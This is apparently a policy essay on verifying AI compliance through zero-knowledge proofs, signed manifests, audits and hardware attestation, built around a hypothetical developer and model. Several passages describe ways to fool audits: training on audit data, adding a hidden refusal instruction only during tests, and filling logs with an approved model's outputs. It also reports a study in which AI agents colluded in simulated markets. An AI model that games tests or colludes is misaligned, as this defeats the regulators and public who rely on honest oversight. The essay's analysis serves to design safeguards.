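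Buterin's argument about timing also applies to the power to replace keys. FlashProve is an unmaintained prototype. An authority that used something like it now would probably discover faults every few months, so it would need broad power to replace keys. A law could grant that power for a fixed number of years and then limit instant suspensions to faults that anyone can verify, such as a pair of contradictory proofs.

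## Who should write and sign the manifest?

If the manifest's rule lets N-4 fail half of its safety tests, Northfield can produce valid proofs of compliance without making the public any safer. Whoever writes the manifest is therefore making policy, even if the work looks like engineering.

*Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice* (Luck, Franzese-McLaughlin and colleagues, 2026) shows that even a rule that sounds strict can produce worthless proofs. In its example, an insurer must prove that its claims model is more than 95% accurate on an auditor's dataset, but wants to save money by denying claims. Because the insurer sees the dataset before committing to a model, it can add every audit case to its training data with the correct answer, along with slightly altered copies labelled "deny". A decision tree trained on this data gets the audit cases right and denies nearly every other claim.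 The proofs still verify because the insurer's statements about the training and the score are true.

In the team's experiments, a model could score over 99% on the audit data and under 30% on fresh cases from the same population. Common statistical tests failed to flag the doctored training data. Six of the nine published certification schemes the team reviewed were at least partly vulnerable. Most of the experiments used decision trees on small datasets, and the results for neural networks are preliminary. But developers can also train a language model on a known test, so language models probably have the same problem.

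### A fuller manifest for N-4

The short manifest for N-4 left out how the authority decided that the model deserved approval. A fuller one might look like this, with an asterisk beside each entry that depends on somebody's judgement:

```
manifest:          N-4, version 3, replaces version 2
model:             fingerprint 7c1e...a9
scope *:           every reply to the public, including in partners' apps
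rule 1:            every reply in scope comes from the model above
rule 2 *:          the model helps with at most 2% of the harmful
                   requests in the test
test set *:        4,000 requests, drawn at random from pool 5e90...b2
                   after Northfield publishes the model's fingerprint
attempts *:        two a year
grading *:         automatic grader G-2; people recheck 400 replies
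verification key:  vk-0031
valid *:           1 January to 30 June
on failure *:      explanation within 24 hours, suspension after 7 days
author:            (who wrote this version, and who asked for changes)
signature:         (the authority's)
```

Under rule 2, N-4 passes if it helps with at most 80 of the 4,000 requests. If it would help with 3% of all such requests, its chance of passing is less than one in ten thousand. If it would help with 1%, it passes almost every time. Chance matters more close to the threshold. A model with a true rate of 2.3% has about an 11% chance of passing on one attempt, but about a 69% chance of passing at least once if Northfield could try ten times with fresh requests. The limit on attempts may therefore matter as much as the threshold.

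Luck and colleagues give a general formula for the size of the test. If the test has $n$ questions and the authority accepts a margin $\delta$ on either side of the pass mark, the chance of a wrong verdict on a model outside that margin is at most

$$2e^{-2n\delta^2}.$$

With 40,000 questions and a margin of one percentage point, this comes to about 0.0007. The formula holds for any failure rate, so it is very conservative when failures are rare. The figures for N-4 come from a direct binomial calculation, which shows that 4,000 questions are enough.

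The author has even more leeway in choosing the questions. If the pool consists of crude requests that any model would refuse, N-4 will pass whatever the threshold. Luck and colleagues would defeat the insurer's trick by making the developer commit to its model before the auditor draws the questions, and the manifest for N-4 requires the same order.

At FlashProve's measured speed, one H100 could prove all 4,000 replies in about ten hours, assuming again that N-4 is about the size of Maverick. But the proofs would show only that N-4 wrote the replies. Somebody still has to decide which ones helped with the harmful request, and a grader that misses one harmful reply in five would report a true rate of 2.5% as 2%.

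The manifest's scope and dates are easy to overlook. If the scope covered only Northfield's own website, the company could run an unapproved model in its partners' apps without breaking the rule. A five-year manifest would still be in force after its evidence was out of date, because people keep finding new ways to get harmful help from old models, but a one-month manifest would leave Northfield constantly dependent on the goodwill of whoever renews it.

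### Two ways to protect a rule from the people it binds

The obvious precaution is to stop the developer from writing its own rule. Gopalakrishna (2026), in *Zero-Knowledge Predicate Proofs Between AI Agents*, built a system that does this for AI agents within one company. In the main example, a share-trading agent has to show that a client's $7.35 million order is within a $10 million limit without revealing the amount. The company's governance team keeps a registry of such checks. Each entry has a version number, a limit and an owner, and the team signs it with a governance key. If agents could add their own entries, a hijacked agent could register a higher limit and comply with that instead.

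The program that verifies the proofs checks the team's signature when an entry goes into the registry and whenever it reads the entry. The system behaved as intended in all eleven of Gopalakrishna's experiments, most of which were attacks. It rejected an unsigned check and a check signed with the wrong key. It also rejected a proof made for a different version of a rule, so nobody could keep using an old, lax version after the team had tightened it.

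These results show that the signatures keep out people without the key. The signatures don't protect against a captured governance team, because the design assumes that nobody has compromised the key, and Gopalakrishna leaves open who should define the checks.

A signature also doesn't show where a rule came from. *KNOX* (Duddu, Caulfield and He, 2026) addresses that problem with secure hardware instead of zero-knowledge proofs. KNOX is a test environment in which regulators can check what an AI agent did without seeing the model's weights. For each user request, a planning model writes a manifest that lists the tools the agent may use, the order in which it should use them, and the regulations that apply. The hardware then signs an attestation that ties the manifest to the request, regulations and tool list it was based on. If someone later swaps in a looser manifest, it won't match the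 attestation.

A monitor compares every action with the manifest. The team tested it on simulated tasks with 40 sets of tools, including Gmail and Slack. Exact checks, such as whether the agent had called the expected tool with the expected inputs, made no mistakes, although the monitor needed help from the operating system to catch forbidden operations hidden inside a tool. To check compliance with two privacy laws, the EU's GDPR and America's HIPAA, the team had to use another language model as a judge. The judge blocked every unlawful disclosure by two of the three agents tested but only 81.8% of those by the third. It also blocked 4% to 10% of lawful disclosures.

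The attestation proves that a particular planning model produced the manifest from particular inputs, but not that the manifest is a sensible reading of the law. In KNOX the developer runs the planning model, so a regulator would have to examine that model too. An AI authority could link a manifest to its sources without using a planning model. The manifest for N-4 could include fingerprints of the legal text, the final public draft and the source code for vk-0031. A court could then trace each entry to its origin, and the signature would show who had taken responsibility for the manifest.

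### From legal duties to computable statements

Some legal duties are easy to turn into checks. "Serve only approved models" becomes a check that a model's fingerprint is on a list. The EU AI Act already provides a numerical threshold for general-purpose models, presuming that they have high-impact capabilities if their training took more than $10^{25}$ calculations. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) points out that the Act itself sets this criterion and doesn't leave it to standards. According to Gopalakrishna, the kinds of statement that work well are comparisons with a limit, membership of a set, and combinations of these.

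Radoslavov's *ZKAP* makes a similar division from a lawyer's point of view. It proposes turning the quantifiable duties in the AI Act and the EU's cybersecurity directive into equations, and leaving judgments of reasonableness, proportionality and legitimate interest to people. ZKAP has no prototype and no independent review, and Radoslavov has filed patent applications on it, so it is weak evidence that such a system would work. But the division seems right, because an official judging whether a measure is proportionate has to weigh its benefits against its burdens in a particular case, and two well-informed officials can disagree without either making an error that a program could detect.

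A scheme can still record such a judgement. Northfield could prove that a named official signed a finding of proportionality about N-4 on a given date, but it could not prove that the finding was correct.

Some duties fall between these extremes and become computable once somebody picks a number. The AI Act requires high-risk systems to achieve an "appropriate" level of accuracy. A program can't check whether accuracy is "appropriate", but it can check whether it reaches, say, 95%, so whoever picks the number decides how strict the law is. Sometimes nobody has a good number. *Computational Compliance for AI Regulation* (2026) cites critics who doubt that anyone can measure compliance with parts of the AI Act, because researchers haven't agreed on benchmarks for bias or for how well people can interpret a model.

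Whoever writes the manifest will be tempted to encode only the easy duties. *An Empirical Study and Assessment of EU AI Act Compliance Checkers* (Tao, Kahraman and colleagues, 2026) examined twelve tools that claim to tell developers what the Act requires of them. The tools covered the rules that sort systems into risk classes fairly consistently, but covered data governance, robustness and cybersecurity much less. The team warns of a false sense of compliance. These tools are mostly online questionnaires, and a cryptographic certificate with the same gaps would probably mislead people more because it would look more authoritative.

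Translation also introduces errors that are hard to see. *Implementing Computational Law in Wolfram Language for the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes an experiment in which a language model translated English rules into code. Three of the four translations that passed as acceptable contained silent errors of meaning, and in another part of the work the rules were right but their tests were wrong. Four translations are far too few to estimate an error rate, but they show that code can run properly and still misstate the law. *Can Legislation Be Made Machine-Readable in PROLEG?* (2026) recommends having experts validate each machine-drafted rule and keeping it linked to its legal source text. Both steps seem like minimum requirements for any manifest that can take a product off the market.

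### Who could write the manifest?

The main candidates have different strengths, which the table sets out roughly.

| Author | Expertise | Accountability | Speed | Likely route of capture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legislature | Low on technical detail | High: voters can remove members | Years | Lobbying, donations, text drafted by industry |
| Regulator | Moderate, since companies pay engineers more | Fairly high: courts and ministers | Months | Dependence on developers for information, staff who hope for jobs in industry, political pressure |
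| Technical standards body | High | Low: the public doesn't choose its members | Years | Companies supply most of the experts |
| Licensed private body | Potentially high | Moderate: the state can withdraw its licence | Weeks or months | Developers pay it and can go elsewhere |
| Developer | Highest for its own model | Mainly to its owners | Days | It needs none, because it already has the interest |
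| Mixed board | High if it can pay members | Depends on who appoints them | Months | Members with the most staff and time dominate |

In his study of regulatory capture, *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971), George Stigler argued that industries often seek out regulation and shape it for their own benefit. One of his examples was the limits American states set on truck weights in the early 1930s, which varied widely. Stigler found that limits tended to be higher where farms had many trucks, and where railways carried freight over distances too long for trucks to compete. The relative strength of lobbies thus helped determine what looked like an engineering limit. It could also influence the 2% figure in N-4's manifest.

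Daniel Carpenter and David Moss, who edited *Preventing Regulatory Capture* (2014), want people to use the word "capture" more carefully. They argue that showing capture takes more than a weak rule; it also takes evidence that the industry deliberately pushed the rule away from the public interest. They regard capture as a matter of degree, which makes it worth looking for safeguards even if none is perfect.

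AI regulation seems especially prone to capture. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) attributes this to the speed of technical change, companies' knowledge advantage over regulators, and the concentration of resources in a few firms. Wei, Ezell and colleagues (2024) interviewed 17 experts for *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?*, and most named agenda-setting as a channel of influence. Companies that can decide which risks officials worry about may not need to argue over the threshold.

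A captured rule can be strict as well as lax. According to *Law Proofing the Future*, companies have strong incentives to frame problems so that the solution is a rule they are best placed to satisfy. For instance, a manifest that required a FlashProve proof would shut out competitors whose models don't use a mixture of experts, and its author could present the requirement as a neutral technical choice.

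The best current example of technical rule-writing for AI is the European standards process. The AI Act sets general requirements, and the European Commission has asked two standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, to work out the details. Companies don't have to follow the resulting standards, but once the Commission cites a standard in the EU's *Official Journal*, a company that follows it is presumed to comply with the corresponding part of the Act. *Bathtubs, Boundaries, and Sandboxes* (2026) groups the Commission's AI Office with these bodies as translators of general requirements into detailed ones when the office writes guidelines and codes of practice.

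The standards bodies have plenty of expertise, but they have been slow. *AI Agents Under EU Law* counts contributions from more than 1,000 experts across five working groups. CEN and CENELEC accepted the Commission's request in May 2023, according to *Lost in Vagueness* (2025), and *Self-Certification of High-Risk AI Systems* (2026) describes the set of standards as still incomplete in January 2026, more than two and a half years later. If a manifest took that long, Northfield would probably have retired the model it described.

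Representation is a more serious weakness. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) reports that the committee's members come largely from industry. Academics and civil society groups may take part, but few do, often because they lack money or don't know they can. The Commission may write its own binding specifications only if the standards process fails. *Mapping the Regulatory Learning Space for the EU AI Act* (2025) describes a concern that the standards will serve large companies better than citizens and small firms.

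This evidence shows who helps write the standards. It does not show that anyone has deliberately weakened one, so it does not meet Carpenter and Moss's test for capture. A regulator would not automatically do better, since *Regulating AI Agents* finds that industry also played a large part in shaping the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models.

Licensed private bodies might be faster, but if Northfield can choose which one writes its manifest, they will have a commercial reason to make it easy to satisfy. It makes more sense for them to check a rule that somebody else has written. Northfield should be able to propose tests and point out mistakes, because it knows N-4 best, but it should have no vote.

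A regulator and a board could reasonably share the work. Setting the threshold, the scope and the expiry date means deciding how much risk the public should accept, so a regulator who answers to elected politicians should do it. A board of engineers, lawyers, safety researchers and representatives of the public could then write the test and translate the legal duties. The board should pay its outside members for their time, because lack of money keeps such people out of the European committee. The board would still depend partly on developers for information, but the regulator could reject its draft, and a developer that wanted a weaker rule would have to persuade both the board and the regulator.

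### Separating the author from the signer

Whoever writes the manifest should not also control the manifest-signing key. *Protocol-Embedded Compliance for Privacy-Preserving, Non-Custodial Digital Payments* (De Simone, Goodell and Samakovitis, 2026) proposes a similar division for digital cash. A regulatory authority sets the rules, and a registry publishes them under a version number. A separate service checks each payment and signs the result together with that number. The authority can change a rule by publishing a new version, without altering the payment system. The proposal shows that the roles can be separated, but it is only a design on paper and doesn't show how such institutions would behave.

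For N-4, the board would sign the text it had approved with its own key, and a separate office would hold the manifest-signing key. The verifier's program would accept a manifest only with both signatures. Before signing, the office would check that the regulator had approved the threshold, that the public comment period had ended, and that the published source code produced vk-0031. The office could refuse to sign but could not change the text. A thief who stole the office's key could no longer approve a dangerous model or swap in a lax verification key alone, and neither could a captured board.

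This arrangement has drawbacks. A signer can end up approving everything without scrutiny, or become a second target for lobbyists. If one minister appoints both the board and the signer, the two are separate mainly in name. A signer who refuses everything can also keep an old, lax rule in force. The law could limit the grounds for refusal to the items on the signer's checklist, require written reasons within two weeks, and let a court overrule her.

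If the board publishes each draft along with the comments it received, outsiders can see that Northfield asked to raise the first draft's limit from 1% to 2%, and what reason it gave. Carpenter and Moss want this sort of evidence before anyone alleges capture. A permanent version history would preserve it after the officials involved had left, and should be free to read. According to *Mapping the Regulatory Learning Space for the EU AI Act*, standards bodies have charged for access to harmonised standards, even though these have legal effect, and the practice led to litigation.

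Expiry dates force the authors to reconsider a rule, but a government that disliked Northfield could also use them to shut the company down quietly by not renewing the manifest. One remedy is to extend an expired manifest once, for say 60 days, if the board has missed its deadline, and to make the board explain the delay in public. The extension shouldn't apply if N-4 has failed its new test.

The manifest should also state the consequence of failure in advance. Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues (2026), in *Institutional AI*, simulated markets in which AI agents could collude by dividing up the products. Severe collusion occurred in 50% of the runs without rules. A written ban in the agents' instructions brought no reliable improvement. When the team instead used a public manifest of rules and sanctions, with a program that applied the sanctions, the figure fell to 5.6%. Each condition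 had 90 runs. The experiment tested the manifest and its enforcement together, so it can't show how much publication alone contributed, and companies may not react as chatbots do. Still, it suggests that a published rule without a credible consequence won't achieve much.

### Publishing the rule without giving away the test

If the authority publishes its test, developers can train their models to pass it. This is a strong objection because Luck and colleagues found that their attacks worked even when the cheating company knew only a small part of the audit data. They conclude that a secure audit probably can't rely on public test data or reuse questions that the developer has largely seen.

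The authority can avoid most of this by publishing everything except the questions. The public needs to know the threshold, the kinds of request in the pool, how the draw works and what counts as help. It doesn't need the exact wording before the test. The authority could proceed like this:

1. It writes the pool of requests and publishes the pool's fingerprint before it knows which models will take the test.
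2. Northfield publishes the fingerprint of N-4.
3. A public random draw selects 4,000 requests from the pool.
4. Northfield runs N-4 on them and proves that the replies came from the committed model.
5. The authority publishes the selected requests and never uses them again.

Northfield can't tune the model to the selected questions because it commits to N-4 before the draw, and the authority commits to the pool first, so it can't add questions chosen to make Northfield fail. Some requests, such as those about biological weapons, may be too dangerous to publish even afterwards. A judge could read those in private and check that they match the fingerprint.

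The procedure fails if Northfield steals the pool of questions or bribes someone who wrote it. The authority could reduce that risk by having people write new questions after Northfield has committed, but those writers could then tailor the questions to a company they disliked. A large pool from several teams that don't see one another's work is probably the better compromise, since Northfield would have to steal from or bribe most of the teams to learn most of the questions.

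Fresh questions also cost money. If ten developers renewed their manifests twice a year on different dates, and each renewal took a new set of 4,000 questions, the authority would use up 80,000 a year. If they all published their fingerprints by the same two deadlines, one set could serve all ten each time, and the authority would use 8,000 a year. A company that released a model between deadlines could pay for a separate set.

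Even if the draw is perfectly secret, the authority learns only how N-4 handles requests like those in the pool. Luck and colleagues' guarantee has the same limit, since it covers only fresh data from the distribution that the auditor samples. If users discover in March that N-4 will explain something dangerous when asked in verse, and the pool contains no verse, N-4 can keep passing. The board would have to add such requests to the pool before the next renewal, and the regulator would need a way to order an early retest if the problem couldn't wait until June.

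## Who should check the proofs and vouch for what goes into them?

The public needs little trust in whoever checks Northfield's proofs, because anyone can repeat the check. If a newspaper doubts the authority's announcement that all 300 sampled proofs passed, it can run its own verifier on the same files.

An official checker could still abuse its position by choosing which replies to sample or by keeping quiet about a failure. Drawing the sample publicly at random takes that choice away from the checker. The checker also can't hide a failure if Northfield has to publish its proofs by a fixed deadline, because everyone can then see a missing proof as easily as a failed one.

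Trust matters much more for what goes into the proofs than for checking them. A valid proof about N-4 doesn't show that any user received the reply, that the log lists every conversation, or that Northfield has no other servers. Gopalakrishna identifies the same gap in a study of trading agents.

### False and missing inputs

Under the fuller manifest, Northfield has to prove that N-4 wrote the 4,000 test replies, so it can't use another model for the test. But it could put a hidden instruction before every test question, telling N-4 to refuse anything remotely dangerous, and leave it out when serving the public. The weights and their fingerprint would be the same in both cases. The instruction is part of the prompt, so the manifest can include its fingerprint and the verifier can reject any proof that used a different instruction. The proof doesn't cover filters that block a reply after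 the model has written it, or tools that Northfield connects to the model, so an inspector would have to look at those.

The log could also be false. Northfield could send users replies from an unapproved model, then run N-4 on the same prompts to fill the log, and every sampled proof would pass. Only the users know what they received, so they have to help check the log. For instance, the law could require Northfield to send a signed receipt with each reply, containing a hash of the prompt and the reply. The user's app could then check that the same hash is in the log.

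A Merkle tree lets the app do this check with little data and computation. Northfield hashes the log entries in pairs, then hashes the results in pairs, until one hash is left, which it publishes as its hourly digest. To show that an entry is in a log of a million, it sends the user about twenty neighbouring hashes. The app uses them to recompute the final hash and compares it with the published digest. If the two don't match, the user has a receipt signed by Northfield as evidence.

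Very few users would need to do this. Suppose that Northfield handles a million conversations a day and falsifies the log for 1% of them. If one app in a thousand checks its receipts, the checks would catch about ten of the 10,000 falsified conversations on the first day, and the chance of catching none would be less than one in 20,000. However, receipts don't help when the customer is in on the deception, because a favoured customer who wanted the unapproved model would not complain about getting it.

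Receipts also don't help with servers that have no outside users. If a rule covered Northfield's internal use of AI, the authority would need chip purchase records, electricity bills, inspections and tips from employees. These would probably reveal a large hidden data centre, but a single server with eight H100s draws only about 10 kilowatts, too little to notice in an ordinary data centre's electricity bill.

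Two developers could therefore submit equally good proofs and deserve different verdicts. *The AI Evaluability Gap* (Srivastava and Sah, 2026) illustrates the general point with two hypothetical hospitals that use the same diagnostic system and both report 94% accuracy. One introduced it through a randomised rollout and kept records that outsiders can check, while the other has only the accuracy figure. By the same reasoning, a regulator should have more confidence in a developer whose users check receipts and whose buildings inspectors have visited than in one that offers only proofs.

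### Proofs of how a company trained its model

The EU's threshold of $10^{25}$ calculations depends on developers' own reports of how much computing power they used in training. In *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible* (June 2026), Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang propose replacing those reports with proofs. Their design tries to deal with false inputs directly.

Before training starts, the developer commits to a private specification of the training procedure, the dataset and the starting weights. During training, its chips compute Merkle fingerprints of intermediate results at every step and link them in a chain. The developer could still invent a consistent set of fingerprints for a training run that never happened, so an auditor installs a tap on the cables between the machines to independently record hashes of the traffic. The developer later has to show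 that its fingerprints match what the tap recorded.

The scheme produces three types of proof:

- A genesis proof ties the commitment to real hardware. The auditor picks random items from the committed dataset, and the developer proves that it carried out one full training step on them.
- Step proofs cover later moments that the auditor chooses at random. The developer reruns the step from stored weights and proves that the results match the chain and the tap.
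- An ex-ante attestation enforces a promise that the developer made at the start, such as a limit on computing power. Each step proof carries a running total $F_t=F_{t-1}+f_t$, where $f_t$ is the computation in step $t$, and no valid proof exists once $F_t$ exceeds the promised limit.

The auditor checks only a sample of the numbers in each calculation. If the auditor samples 4,605 numbers at random, the chance of missing a change to at least 1% of the numbers in the calculation is at most about one in $10^{20}$. A change to one number in a million would escape a single check more than 99% of the time, though such a small change might not achieve much.

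Unlike FlashProve, the system would check the floating-point arithmetic that the chips actually performed. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues estimate that this would add 2% to 10% to the developer's costs for a run the size of Llama 3.1 405B, or $2 million to $10 million on a budget of $100 million. Most of the extra cost comes from making the chips do their arithmetic in a fixed order, so that a rerun gives exactly the same numbers.

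They estimate that a deployable proof of concept is about 36 months away, around the middle of 2029. That seems optimistic, because they list thirteen open problems and nobody has yet produced a zero-knowledge proof of backpropagation, the calculation that adjusts a model's weights in training, for a full language model in native floating-point arithmetic. Their first target for such a proof is a model with a million parameters, and Maverick has 400,000 times as many. They acknowledge that they would have to redesign the protocol if they found a fundamental obstacle to proving backpropagation.

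The design also covers only the initial training phase of dense models, which use all their weights for every token. It doesn't yet cover mixture-of-experts models, later reinforcement learning, or training across several data centres. FlashProve works only for mixture-of-experts models, so no model could currently use both systems.

Several parties would still need to be trustworthy even if all this worked:

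| Party | What others have to trust it to do |
|---|---|
| Auditor | Install the tap honestly, and keep its random choices secret until the developer's chain is fixed |
| Maker of the tap | Build a device that records the traffic correctly and leaks none of it |
| Maker of the network card, if a card replaces the tap | Protect the keys with which its cards sign reports |
| Developer | Declare every cluster that it uses for training |

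The tap is a risk to the developer too. It reads the traffic before hashing it, so a dishonest auditor could use it to steal the secrets that the proofs protect. The running total also counts only the training in the committed chain. If Northfield copied the weights to an undeclared cluster and trained them further there, the total would be correct for the chain but useless as a measure of all the training done.

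Hardware errors also complicate auditing. Chips sometimes corrupt data without warning, and Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues estimate between 100 and 1,000 such events in a run of this size. An auditor therefore can't treat every mismatch as fraud. But a developer could disguise deliberate changes as faults, so somebody would have to set a limit on how many mismatches are acceptable.

### The chip maker's word

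The cheaper version of the design replaces the auditor's tap with a network card that signs its own reports. This is a form of attestation, and it requires trusting the card's manufacturer instead of the auditor.

In a typical system, the manufacturer puts a secret key in each device and signs a certificate for the matching public key. A verifier checks the device's signature, then the certificate, then the manufacturer's public key. Anyone who controls the manufacturer's signing key can therefore create certificates for devices that don't exist. A government with power over the manufacturer could order it to do so, perhaps in secret. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues consider dependence on a few vendors a serious weakness for any international agreement, where the parties can't rely on one company's supply chain.

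An attacker may be able to forge attestations without the manufacturer's help. Researchers published attacks in 2025 and 2026 that defeated the protections of several widely used server chips. Some of the attacks required physical access to a machine and fairly cheap equipment, and some yielded attestation keys, which let the researchers sign false statements that passed the normal checks. Chip makers generally reply that they didn't design these products to withstand attackers with physical access.

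That answer may satisfy a bank that rents servers from a reputable cloud company, because the bank mainly worries about remote hackers. It is much less reassuring for a compliance scheme, because the suspect owns the building where the servers are kept. Northfield could take one server apart, extract its key and use that key to vouch for machines running any software it liked.

The authority could make this harder with tamper-evident seals and surprise inspections. It could also keep a list of every device's identity and investigate if one device appeared to be doing the work of fifty. Attestation would then be useful as an easy daily check that inspectors verify from time to time, but it should not replace the inspectors.

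### Who appoints, pays and dismisses the checkers?

Proofs and hardware leave gaps that people have to fill, so it matters a lot who those people work for. The main candidates differ as follows.

| Checker | Who appoints it? | Who pays? | Who can dismiss it? | What can it see? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| State body | Government | Taxpayers, or a levy on developers | Government, within the law | Whatever the law lets it inspect |
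| Auditor under the Illinois law | Developer | Developer | Developer, presumably by hiring another the next year | What it can obtain from the developer |
| Verifier designated by California | The state designates it and a client hires it | Client, at market rates | The client can go elsewhere, and the state can end the designation | What the client's contract allows |
| Evaluator embedded in the laboratory | Developer, by voluntary agreement | No law settles this | Developer, by ending the agreement | Potentially the most |
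| The public | Nobody | Volunteers, universities, newsrooms | Nobody | Published proofs, logs and receipts |

Illinois has gone furthest towards compulsory audits. Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026), in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, explain that the act, SB 315, covers companies with annual revenue above $500 million that train models with more than $10^{26}$ operations. From 1 January 2028, each must hire an independent third party every year to audit its compliance with the act and its internal controls. The auditor must have technical expertise in the safety of such models. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* adds that neither the company nor the auditor may have a financial interest in the other.

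Illinois General Assembly's *SB0315* requires the auditor to disclose its methods, the information it reviewed and any conflicts of interest, and the lead auditor to sign the results. The developer can redact the report to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity or public safety, among other grounds, but must describe and justify the redactions as far as it safely can. The state agency and the attorney general get the redacted copy, and the redactions still apply if they ask to see the report. The people who might act on an audit could therefore know less about it than the developer does.

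A company that skips the audit faces a small fine, up to $1 million the first time (less than 0.2% of the annual revenue of any company the act covers) and up to $3 million after that. The act's whistleblower protections may be at least as useful, because an employee can report a hidden server that an auditor never hears about. Large developers must also send the agency regular summaries of any assessments of catastrophic risk from using their models internally, a use that proofs about public replies would not cover.

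California passed two laws in September 2026 that regulate auditors. Under one of them, SB 813, the state's Government Operations Agency will designate "independent verification organizations" with expertise in assessing AI risks. According to the enacted text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), the agency has until January 2028 to set the criteria and the procedures for suspending or ending a designation. Grounds to consider include conflicts of interest, misleading reports and lapses in cybersecurity. A designated organisation may take market-rate fees from the company it assesses, as long as the payment doesn't depend on the result.

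No company has to use one. Senator Jerry McNerney's office calls the law a "voluntary flexible framework". In a much more ambitious early version, described in the bill history in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), private bodies would have certified models and withdrawn certificates from those that fell short. In a lawsuit over harm caused by a certified model, the court would have presumed that the developer had taken reasonable care, which would have given developers a strong reason to look for a lenient certifier. Under the enacted law, an audit is relevant evidence in such a case but doesn't decide it.

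The companion law, AB 1405, creates a public register of AI auditors. From 2029, anyone selling audits of the controls that state law requires for AI systems must register. Under the independence rules set out in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), auditors may not assess their own work, and a firm may not assign someone who, as the client's employee in the previous twelve months, had a significant role in the subject of the audit. The audit report must list any important gaps in the auditor's evidence or access, and that list would be a natural place to record that nobody had looked for unreported servers. The agency can remove an auditor from the register after giving notice and a chance to respond.

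Earlier drafts barred auditors from taking a job with the client within twelve months of finishing an audit. The final version bars them from seeking or accepting such a job only while they are taking part in the audit, so an auditor could start work at Northfield days after signing a favourable report.

Rules like these limit conflicts of interest, but the client still chooses the auditor, and there is good evidence that this matters. In the Indian state of Gujarat, polluting factories used to hire and pay their own environmental auditors. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors*, worked with the regulator to test an alternative in a randomised experiment. The new system assigned auditors to factories at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central pool, and had other inspectors repeat some of their measurements. These auditors were 80% less likely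 to report falsely that a factory met the pollution limit, and the factories also polluted less. The experiment changed several things at once, so it can't show which change mattered most.

An AI authority could try the same approach. Illinois already divides the cost of running its act among the large developers, and a similar levy could pay for audits. The authority could draw Northfield's auditor at random from a list like California's and appoint it for, say, three years. Northfield could object to a conflict of interest, but could not dismiss the auditor for an unwelcome finding. The main practical problem is that few organisations have the expertise, and random selection achieves little if there are only two candidates.

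A state body avoids commercial dependence only if it has legal powers. In September 2026, Anthropic declined to submit its latest model to a leading British AI safety institute for testing, according to Semafor's *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (2026). When testing is voluntary, the developer can pick the tester or do without one. Semafor also reports that the Trump administration has declined to publish its AI security framework, and that groups on the left and the right have asked for its release. A state checker that applies secret standards is hard to hold to account, and a company that fails can't easily tell whether it broke a rule or was failed for political reasons.

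Embedded evaluators could fill more of the gaps than anyone else. An evaluator working inside Northfield can see which machines are running, ask engineers about an unexplained cluster, and compare the log with the service. In September 2026, Amodei proposed in his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* that AI companies host such evaluators from outside organisations. Anthropic committed to doing so, and the news agency ANI reported that Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, promised to match the commitment. Either company could withdraw its promise.

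Under Anthropic's existing policy, an outside party reviews the company's risk report if the model is "highly capable" and Anthropic considers the report significantly redacted, according to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*. Whether a review happens can therefore depend on Anthropic's own judgment. In June, Anthropic (2026) also proposed that governments require developers to engage external evaluators and answer to the state, which would be a firmer basis for review than a company's promise.

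People who share an office with a company for years may also start to see things its way. America's Nuclear Regulatory Commission deals with this by stationing its own inspectors at power plants and replacing them after at most seven years. The plants pay fees to the commission, but they can't choose or dismiss the inspectors. Evaluators at Northfield would be more useful on similar terms, with a legal right to report to the authority without asking Northfield first.

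It makes sense to have state-appointed embedded evaluators vouch for the inputs and to let anyone check the proofs. The public can't enter a data centre to inspect the inputs, but nobody can remove it from the role of checker. Each quarter, the evaluators should sign and publish a statement of what they inspected and what they couldn't, so that outsiders know which parts depend on someone's word.

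### What happened with web certificates

The web has relied on this mixture of mathematics and people's word since the 1990s. When someone visits a bank's website, the browser checks a certificate from a company, called a certificate authority, that vouches that a certain key belongs to the bank's address. Websites choose and pay their certificate authorities, much as developers in Illinois will choose and pay their auditors. Any authority the browser accepts can normally vouch for any website, so one bad authority endangers the users of every website.

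In the summer of 2011, a hacker broke into DigiNotar, a Dutch certificate authority that issued certificates for the Dutch government, and created more than 500 false certificates, including one for Google's addresses. DigiNotar noticed the intrusion in July and revoked the false certificates it found, but didn't tell the public. The Google certificate was discovered in late August, when an Iranian Gmail user asked why his browser was showing a warning. Google's Chrome had caught the false certificate because it had a built-in list of the keys that Google really used.

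Fox-IT, the security company that investigated, found that users at about 300,000 internet addresses, nearly all in Iran, had encountered the false certificate. It could not list every certificate the hacker had issued, because he had tampered with the logs. DigiNotar had passed its audits. The signatures on the false certificates were genuine, so the browsers' calculations were correct but did not protect users.

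The makers of the main browsers then removed DigiNotar from their lists of trusted authorities. This made all its certificates useless, including those of honest customers, and the company went bankrupt within weeks. The browser makers had this power because their browsers determine which signatures are accepted on each user's computer, though nobody had elected them or given them a legal mandate to regulate certificates.

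Google's engineers also designed Certificate Transparency, in which certificate authorities enter their certificates in public logs. Each log is a Merkle tree, and its operator can prove that today's version contains everything in yesterday's. Since 2018 Chrome has rejected new certificates that lack log operators' signed promises to include them. An authority can still issue a certificate in secret, but most people's browsers won't accept it.

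In 2015, a certificate for google.com that Google had never ordered turned up in the logs. It came from a subsidiary of Symantec, a much larger company than DigiNotar. Symantec first reported 23 improper test certificates, then found 164 more for real domains and 2,458 for domains that nobody had registered. After further problems, the browser makers phased out trust in Symantec's certificates in 2017 and 2018.

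Logs only help if someone reads them. Between February 2024 and August 2025, the Croatian authority Fina issued twelve unauthorised certificates for 1.1.1.1, the address of a widely used service run by the internet company Cloudflare. The certificates were in public logs the whole time, but Cloudflare didn't notice until September 2025.

For N-4, the public history of verification keys could become a log of this kind that also holds every manifest and hourly digest. If verifier programs reject manifests that aren't in the log, nobody could swap in a lax key without leaving a record. Northfield's rivals would have a good reason to watch for such swaps, but the authority should also pay somebody to watch, because Fina's certificates went unnoticed for so long.

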